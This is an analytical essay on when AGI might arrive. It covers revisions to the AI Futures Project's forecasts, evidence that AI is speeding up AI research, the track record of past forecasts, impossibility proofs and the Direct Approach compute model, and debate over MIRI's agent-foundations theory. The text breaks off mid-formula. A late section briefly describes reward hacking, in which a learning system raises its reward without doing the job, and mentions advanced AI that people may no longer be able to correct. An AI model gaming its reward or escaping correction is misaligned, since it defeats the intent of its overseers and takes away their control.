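The forecasts differ partly because of their parameters and partly because of how each forecaster treated the results. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo became more confident because methods based on task length, uplift and company revenue all gave him similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the project team admits it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what it already thought.

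### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The project became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was later than 2027.

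The dates then moved later. At the end of December 2025 the project published a new model, and Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He now expected the main milestones around 2030, and the project forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

Three months later the dates started moving earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028 in April 2026 and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid 2030 and then to January 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to a shorter estimated doubling time for task length. Because new models had kept up the fast growth, the estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the task length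 that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a judgement he could not have derived from a trend.

METR's report on Anthropic caused the largest shift in forecasts, in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

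They then used the new evidence to estimate a date for that milestone in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the gains reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027, only three months away. They tried to find out why their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The shift therefore depends on a model that had just failed a test and on a report whose best evidence outsiders cannot see.

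### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Much of the case for an early date depends on feedback. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. In the simple uplift model, if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before it, the wait falls from 21 months to 18. If doubling times shrink faster than that, most of the progress happens quickly at the end.

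METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that this feedback has begun. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace of progress had about doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

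METR also listed reasons why it could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make growth in any later period look faster by comparison. METR saw nothing that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project.

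Benchmarks outside Anthropic also show a faster pace. Epoch AI tested four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The change seems to have come with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in scores and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

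Sceptics doubt that benchmark scores reflect the work that AI companies do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. On real tasks, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at jobs that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be ten times faster, so Naam expected a gap, but a smaller one.

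A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if each takes four months, it would delay AGI by less than two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If this continues, dates extrapolated from benchmarks will be too early by a growing amount. Five months of data from one company is too little to be sure of the trend.

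*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an article by a forecaster at Redwood Research, estimates that AI can handle tasks about 20 times longer than METR's when the results are cheap and easy to check. The forecaster had expected a factor of only 4. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the lengths are two or three times shorter than METR's, and that gap did not seem to be growing quickly. Both writers agree that AI is much better at work that can be checked automatically, but they disagree about how much of AI research is like that, which matters a great deal for the forecast date.

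### Are important ideas missing?

Some people think that extrapolation will not lead to AGI because it needs ideas that nobody has had yet. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. In the Cybernews poll, a smaller majority, 52.4 per cent, thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

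People can believe this and still expect AGI soon. In the same poll, 66 per cent thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must have held both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

The AAAI question is also out of date. It concerned "current approaches", and companies have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and software that lets models act as agents. A respondent could call these new ideas or just more scaling. Three-quarters of the panel might therefore have been right about the approaches of early 2025 and still be surprised by an early AGI.

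Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on agent foundations, set out the missing-ideas view in more detail in 2023. He estimated a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, and his median was about 2075. He argued that AGI requires significant new ideas about intelligence, comparable to the ideas of search or probability. In his view, such ideas come from a small number of original thinkers and often depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers barely speeds up the process.

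Benson-Tilsen's argument was partly a reply to people who expect AGI soon because companies are rapidly increasing the computing power they use for AI. They reason that developers are quickly moving through the whole range of computing power that AGI could plausibly need. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this reasoning would work if every necessary input were growing, but he says that original thinking about intelligence, unlike computing power, is not growing quickly.

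He also objects to the argument that AGI must be near because nobody can see an obstacle. A bridge stands because someone designed it, not because nobody can name a reason for it to fall, and he sees no one with a design for AGI.

He also thought that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, pick up fragments of human concepts from enormous amounts of text but cannot rework a concept to fit a new situation. When a person talks fluently about a branch of mathematics, we assume they understand it. He thought we could not assume the same of AI, because companies train it on tasks that are short and easy to score.

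Part of this is now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results make it hard to argue that AI falls well short of people at using ideas in new ways, at least in mathematics. They also weaken his claim that only a few human thinkers can supply the missing ideas, since AI may supply some of them.

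Other parts of his argument still hold. He expected AI to look strongest in subjects like mathematics, where experts can check the work. The 2026 results don't show that AI can choose a good research direction when nobody will know for years whether it was right. His point about extrapolation also holds. The benchmark trend steepened because of reasoning models, which were a new idea, so anyone who extends that trend to 2030 is assuming that new ideas will keep arriving, whether from people or from AI.

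### Will institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan rely less on claims about what AI cannot do. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will have to change before AI has most of its effects, and that this will take longer than improving the technology.

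They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project could accept everything they say about offices and hospitals and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because an AI company needs no outside permission to use AI in its own research. The disagreement is over whether research inside such a company also has slow, open-ended steps that faster coding cannot shorten.

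### How past forecasts turned out

The forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked were mostly too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among other things, how AI would score on three benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

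The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about all technology. On the 38 questions that had come due, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

Members of the LEAP panel made similar mistakes. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. A reader pointed out that the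 test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

The people who took part in the AI Digest survey did better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
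| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected AGI much sooner than most researchers did, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. They also greatly overestimated public concern.

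In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who founded 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

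Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 thought AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published its AI solution to one of them 28 years before that. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

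*AI 2027* has one of the better records, considering how extreme it seemed in 2025. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, and in August at 70 to 90 per cent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the uplift to programmers was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had implied. By November Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The project was assessing its own forecast, and the large swings suggest that these estimates are rough.

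A good record of predicting benchmark results is some evidence that a forecaster can predict AGI, because it shows they can judge how quickly measured ability grows. So far, the people who extended the recent trend have predicted benchmark results best. Anyone who forecast AGI for 2050 because they expected slow progress on benchmarks no longer has that reason for the date.

But the date of AGI also depends on how much measured ability is enough, and the benchmark forecasts don't test that. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean. Lifland's median at one point was about 2031, while Erdil expected AGI to take several decades because he thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AI can do real work. Epoch AI found that people in the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about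 as accurate in their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on the long-term risks.

Very few forecasts of AGI have come due, and all of them were too early, because AGI has not arrived. Elon Musk's prediction of 2025 has failed, but a prediction of 2050 cannot be tested for decades. One of the first fair tests will come in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute settles a 2022 tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

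## Can a theory tell us when AGI will arrive?

The forecasts so far rest on judgement and trends, but some researchers have tried to derive an answer mathematically. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published a proof that, in their view, rules out human-like AI for decades. In 2023, Epoch AI used a scaling law to estimate how much computing power would be enough for AI to transform the economy, and the last version of its model gave a date of about 2029.

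### A proof that AI cannot learn to behave like people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer who tries to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

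Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour looks human. If 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

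These terms are generous to the engineer, who has error-free data, may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues still conclude that the problem is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so quickly with n that no computer could solve it when n is large.

They argue by contradiction from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player sees examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The player has to work out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable. Now suppose that someone had a fast method for the engineer's problem. They could use it on the puzzle as follows:

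1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to the learning method, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as a behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "coin toss" if it doesn't.

This would solve every such puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no method can solve the engineer's problem quickly. They also claim that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys". Guest told the IT news site Computable that there would never be enough computing power to make AGI by machine learning, because natural resources would run out long before anyone came close.

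### Does the proof work?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in step 1. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary puzzles. In van Rooij and colleagues' informal description, a symbol stands for the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof the same symbol stands for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly.

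The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. The second kind of distribution includes far stranger cases, such as a "person" who responds to every situation with the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be unpredictable. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on such a case.

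Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

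One possible defence is that people can follow any algorithm, including a hash function, with pen and paper, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps would then be part of the data and could make learning much easier. Leaving them out would create an unnatural problem, like predicting someone's coded messages without seeing the key.

Guerzhoy's reply succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no method can quickly learn everything that a fast program can do, which computer scientists already believed. They didn't prove that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and Guerzhoy thinks it would also have to account for the fact that some network designs suit some kinds of data especially well. He claims only that nobody has proved AGI unlearnable, not that it is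 learnable.

The proof's low bar also creates a problem for the argument, because language models already seem to beat chance by a huge margin. A chatbot's reply to an ordinary question is usually something a person might have written, whereas a random string of the same length almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that success in simple situations will not carry over to situations of human complexity, and that stricter tests keep exposing the differences between models and people. But their theorem does not give the value of n at which the advantage over chance should disappear. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that results in complexity theory put no practical bound on AI, because they mostly describe what happens in the limit to fully general methods.

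Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, adds an argument from evolution. Proofs like this one assume that certain problems have no fast solution. The best-known version of this assumption is P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but which he notes is unproven. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The argument is good against the claim that AGI will never arrive, but weaker against the claim that it won't arrive for decades, since evolution took billions of years.

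Guerzhoy's reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the proof. Van Rooij and Guest have not given up their conclusion. Radboud University lists their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which still cites the proof as grounds for calling AI systems decoys.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assumed that a network can learn to imitate people and asked how much computing power that would take. An influential 2020 model had relied on biological comparisons, and its estimates spanned more than 20 powers of ten. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a method that experiments could test.

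Their central quantity is the length of output that a judge needs to tell a model from a human expert. Suppose a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves, on average, to recognise that an opponent was a program imitating a grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program would probably play about as well as a grandmaster. For text, they measure this length in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word.

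The calculation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap g = L − E therefore measures, per token, how much the model's text differs from human text.

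A perfect judge starts out undecided and adjusts the odds after every token. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by about g in the right direction. If the judge stops at 90 per cent confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1, the average length of text needed is

k = s × 0.8 × ln 9 / g ≈ 1.76 s / g

The 0.8 is the judge's 90 per cent chance of ending up right minus its 10 per cent chance of ending up wrong. The slowdown factor s is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one.

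Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. If developers choose the best split between parameters and data, the law gives a gap of about 716 × (C/6)^(−0.154), using the constants in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28).

Epoch AI used the scientific paper as its benchmark, because AI that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably transform research. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. The median guess for s was 53, so a perfect judge would need 5,600/53 ≈ 106 tokens. The gap must then be 1.76/106 ≈ 0.017, and training a model to that level takes about 10³¹ operations. The largest training run in 2023 used about 10²⁵, a millionth as much. By the same formula, a human judge would need about 680 tokens, or 500 words, to tell that model's text from real text.

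The result depends heavily on s, which Epoch AI estimated from an internal poll. The values of 10 and 290 in this table are roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of that estimate:

| How many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one | Operations needed to imitate a 5,600-token paper |
|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect judge) | 10⁴² |
| 10 | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| 53 | 10³¹ |
| 290 | 10²⁶ |

The range is so wide because the gap closes very slowly. Doubling the length of text that a model can imitate takes about 90 times as much computing power. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring s by paying volunteers to spot machine-written text one word at a time. They also proposed checking the method on games such as chess and Go. They had done neither when they published.

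### What the Direct Approach takes for granted

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model needs an expert's competence to write text that passes for an expert's. This is plausible if the judge is perfect, but less so if the judge needs 53 times as much text, because a model might fool such a judge with a paper that reads well but reports experiments nobody ran. This slowdown factor of 53 cuts the requirement from 10⁴² to 10³¹, so most of the optimism in the estimate comes from using a weaker judge.

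The method also requires the scaling law to hold for training runs a million times larger than any in 2023, and for scientific writing, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to internet text. If the gap stopped shrinking before it reached 0.017, the method would give no answer.

The calculation also treats language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics stay the same and that a long enough sample reveals them. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that this is an approximation. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, partly because the real world lacks these properties. They say no model can capture how people behave in open-ended, constantly changing surroundings. But people cope with those surroundings without an accurate model of them, and it isn't clear why a machine would need one.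 Landgrebe and Smith also attribute rising benchmark scores to contaminated training data, flawed tests and optimisation for the tests. That doesn't explain how AI solved open mathematical problems in 2026, since nobody had written down the solutions for it to copy.

If the assumptions hold, the method gives an upper bound, because a model can be better than people at a task without resembling them, and developers may find an easier way to train it than imitation. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* says that the estimate concerns how hard the training could be, and isn't a prediction of how companies will do it. Companies now use more reinforcement learning, which moves away from imitation by rewarding a model for good results instead of for copying text. The bound could still hold, but it has become less useful as a guide to what AI companies will need.

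### From computing power to a year

Epoch AI combined the requirement with projections of spending and of improvements in hardware and algorithms to estimate a date. Its target was transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution if people used it widely. The first version, in May 2023, gave a median of 2036. The last gave a median of 2029, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050.

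Both versions used the same scaling law. Epoch AI had revised its estimates of how fast spending was growing and algorithms were improving. It had also lowered the requirement, arguing that an upper bound is too high to serve as a central estimate. It multiplied the gap of six powers of ten between 10²⁵ and 10³¹ by five-sevenths, which lowered the requirement from 10³¹ to about 2 × 10²⁹. That fifty-fold cut was a judgement and did not follow from the theory.

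The revisions stopped in early 2024. Epoch AI never presented the model's output as its authors' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47 per cent, which implies a much later median than the model's.

People can accept the Direct Approach model's inputs and still reject its conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (the XPT). The model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 per cent with the experts'. When the institute asked both groups directly for that probability, they gave less than 20 per cent, probably because they doubted that computing power alone would be enough. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from models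 based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, but that the influential models still lack independent validation.

### What a theorem can establish about a date

A theorem can connect quantities such as text length and computing power, but to predict a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast those quantities are growing. Starting from 10²⁵ operations in 2023, developers would reach the requirement of 10³¹ in 2029 if usable computing power, including gains from better algorithms, grew tenfold a year, and in 2035 if it grew threefold a year. The theory is the same in both cases, so the six-year difference comes entirely from the assumed growth rate.

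An impossibility theorem could in principle set an earliest date for AGI, but only if it gave actual numbers. Running times of 2^n and 2^(n/1000) steps are both exponential. When n is 20,000, the second is about a million steps, which a laptop can do in an instant, and the first is a number with more than 6,000 digits. Even a repaired version of van Rooij and colleagues' proof would not show which of these describes human behaviour, so it could not justify a claim about "the next few decades".

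A useful result would be a proof that any method of reaching a stated level of ability needs at least, say, 10⁴⁰ operations. Forecasters could then rule out AGI for as long as nobody could run that many. The proof would need an exact definition of the ability, and forecasters still disagree about what AGI means. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

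## Is rigorous theory pointless while AGI is far away?

Since no theorem can yet date AGI, people with a long-horizon view have to decide whether to work on theory without knowing how long they have. Some of them would leave it alone for now. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A theory is useful only if it fits the system it describes.
2. If AGI is decades away, nobody knows what kind of system it will be.
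3. Later researchers will know more than today's, and there will be more of them.
4. So most theoretical work done now will be wasted.

The conclusion also depends on the seldom-stated assumption that researchers will still have time to develop the theory after they learn what AGI looks like.

### Who holds which premise

The best-known version of the argument that it is too early for such work comes from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might have too many people in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms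 and ideas". His evidence was that Chinese translation programs had been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people.

Ng therefore accepts the premise that nobody knows what AGI will be like. But he was talking about AI turning evil, and did not argue against theory in general. Fortune (2016) reports that he didn't mind other people setting up committees to study the risk, as long as he wasn't on one.

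His comparison also assumes plenty of warning. A colony on Mars would fill up over generations, and the colonists could watch the population grow. Someone who thinks AGI is far away but might arrive suddenly has no reason to accept the comparison.

The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to making the whole argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away. He argued for waiting because people will know more later and can still spend later the resources they save now. He asked his interviewers to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He also argued that people who usefully anticipate a problem nearly always have a concrete design to look at. Engineers can go through the plans for a nuclear power station and ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts, but they can't do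 that with an abstract description.

Hanson still thinks some people should study the problem now, so that somebody knows enough to judge when it's time for serious work on it. He suggested that ten to a hundred would be enough, and thought the intellectual interest of subjects like decision theory might justify a hundred by itself. He complained mainly about the much larger number of people who talk about AI risk, because he feared that the public would stop listening after decades of false alarms.

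Hanson also described the case in which he would be wrong. If AGI will arrive all at once, without warning, and the average wait is 200 years, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year. He agreed that this would be high enough to justify starting now. He thinks such a sudden arrival is unlikely because most innovation comes in small steps. For example, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly after 1800. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, a forum reply, offers the Poincaré conjecture as a counterexample. The problem had been open for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002, and until then nobody knew how close mathematicians were to one.

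Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepted only the premise about later researchers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a 2013 meeting with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on agent foundations. Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve MIRI's philosophical problems, but thought they should do it later, with help from better AI, in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI".

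### Theory that outlasts the machines

In 2015, readers of Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, raised this objection with a hypothetical about Alan Turing. If Turing had tried to stop computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

But Turing's theoretical work has lasted. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, he described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He proved that a single machine of this kind, given the right instructions, can carry out any calculation that any other such machine can. This is true of phones as well as the room-sized computers of the 1940s. Advice about punch cards is now obsolete, but the proof still holds because it doesn't depend on any particular hardware.

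Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, is similar. One of his results gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the limit in bits per second, W is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For a telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second. The formula also works for a radio link if the noise is of the standard random kind.

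*How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by researchers in agent foundations, compares their field to information theory and chaos theory. Shannon showed that text, sound and video all reduce to bits, so engineers didn't need to build a separate line for each. Chaos theory gives weather forecasters a strong reason not to attempt a forecast for a particular day a month ahead. The researchers expect their own field to help in a similar way, by showing what is possible or hopeless, and don't expect it to produce formulas that programmers can use directly. One question they raise about AI is how good or bad the future is likely to be if a powerful AI pursues goals slightly different from ours. They think theorems about this are possible but admit that there are none yet.

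A useful theory has to be true of the system, but it doesn't have to describe the system's parts. The premise that useful theory must fit the machine is false if "fit" means more than being true of the system.

The successes of Turing and Shannon are limited evidence that theory can guide work on AGI. We remember them because their theories lasted, and we have forgotten most of the theories that didn't. Very general results are also often weak. The textbook bound on a model's error rate, for example, holds for every kind of model but is too loose to be much use to engineers working on large neural networks. Shannon was fortunate that a general theory could supply the number engineers most wanted, and nobody knows whether intelligence has a number like that. Both men also had examples to work from: Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and Shannon knew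 telephones and telegraphs well. Theorists of AGI have people, animals and today's AI, which may or may not be enough.

Some problems also carry over from one kind of AI to another. Alexander's example was reinforcement learning, in which any system that learns from rewards might find a way to increase its reward without doing the job. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain have done much the same, pressing a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate themselves. Alexander said he would be extremely surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematical decision-making. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included this problem, called reward hacking, in a list of five practical research problems. Developers do still use reinforcement learning, so Alexander was right that the method would last. But he had only identified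 a lasting problem, and finding a lasting solution is much harder.

### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's mathematics

The most careful case against a particular body of theory came from Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. In 2017 he assessed the part of MIRI's agent foundations research known as "highly reliable agent design", which aimed at a complete and principled theory. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, had divided it into four topics:

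- Realistic world-models: how an AI should learn about a world that it is itself part of.
- Decision theory: how it should choose when other agents can copy it or predict what it will do.
- Logical uncertainty: how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.
- Vingean reflection: how it can trust a more powerful successor without simulating everything the successor will do.

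Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why this work mattered, and he settled on a simple argument. At some point people may no longer be able to correct an advanced AI. If its designers don't understand how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic.

He agreed that AI could be dangerous and that existing formal models of reasoning were unsatisfying, but he thought there was only about a 25 per cent chance that MIRI's mathematics would apply to the first advanced systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a real one. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Two accomplished researchers told him that it had inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than MIRI was claiming.

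Dewey also expected that turning the ideal into a working system would be difficult. Engineers would have to use approximations, which might need too much computing power or lose the properties that made the theory attractive. He said he had no evidence on this. Even a correct description might be useless. For example, a network that learns to predict its next input may count as a rough version of ideal reasoning from evidence, but knowing this might not help an engineer understand how the network works or predict when it will fail.

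Dewey also gave some weight to other people's opinions. Eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, had read five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy and saw little potential in them compared with other work on AI risk. But he recognised that this kind of evidence can mislead, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was a real advance in philosophy.

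Overall, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the theory would help significantly if people did little other alignment research, and about 10 per cent once he counted other research, mainly on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this training would probably work well enough to leave little for MIRI's theory to add. He still wanted some funding for MIRI, because hardly anyone else would support such work and a 10 per cent chance was worth paying for.

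Dewey's doubts were strongest for the case in which AGI comes soon, because it would then probably resemble today's machine learning. Much of the chance he gave the theory came from the possibility that AGI would be something quite different. In symbols, the chance that the theory applies is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

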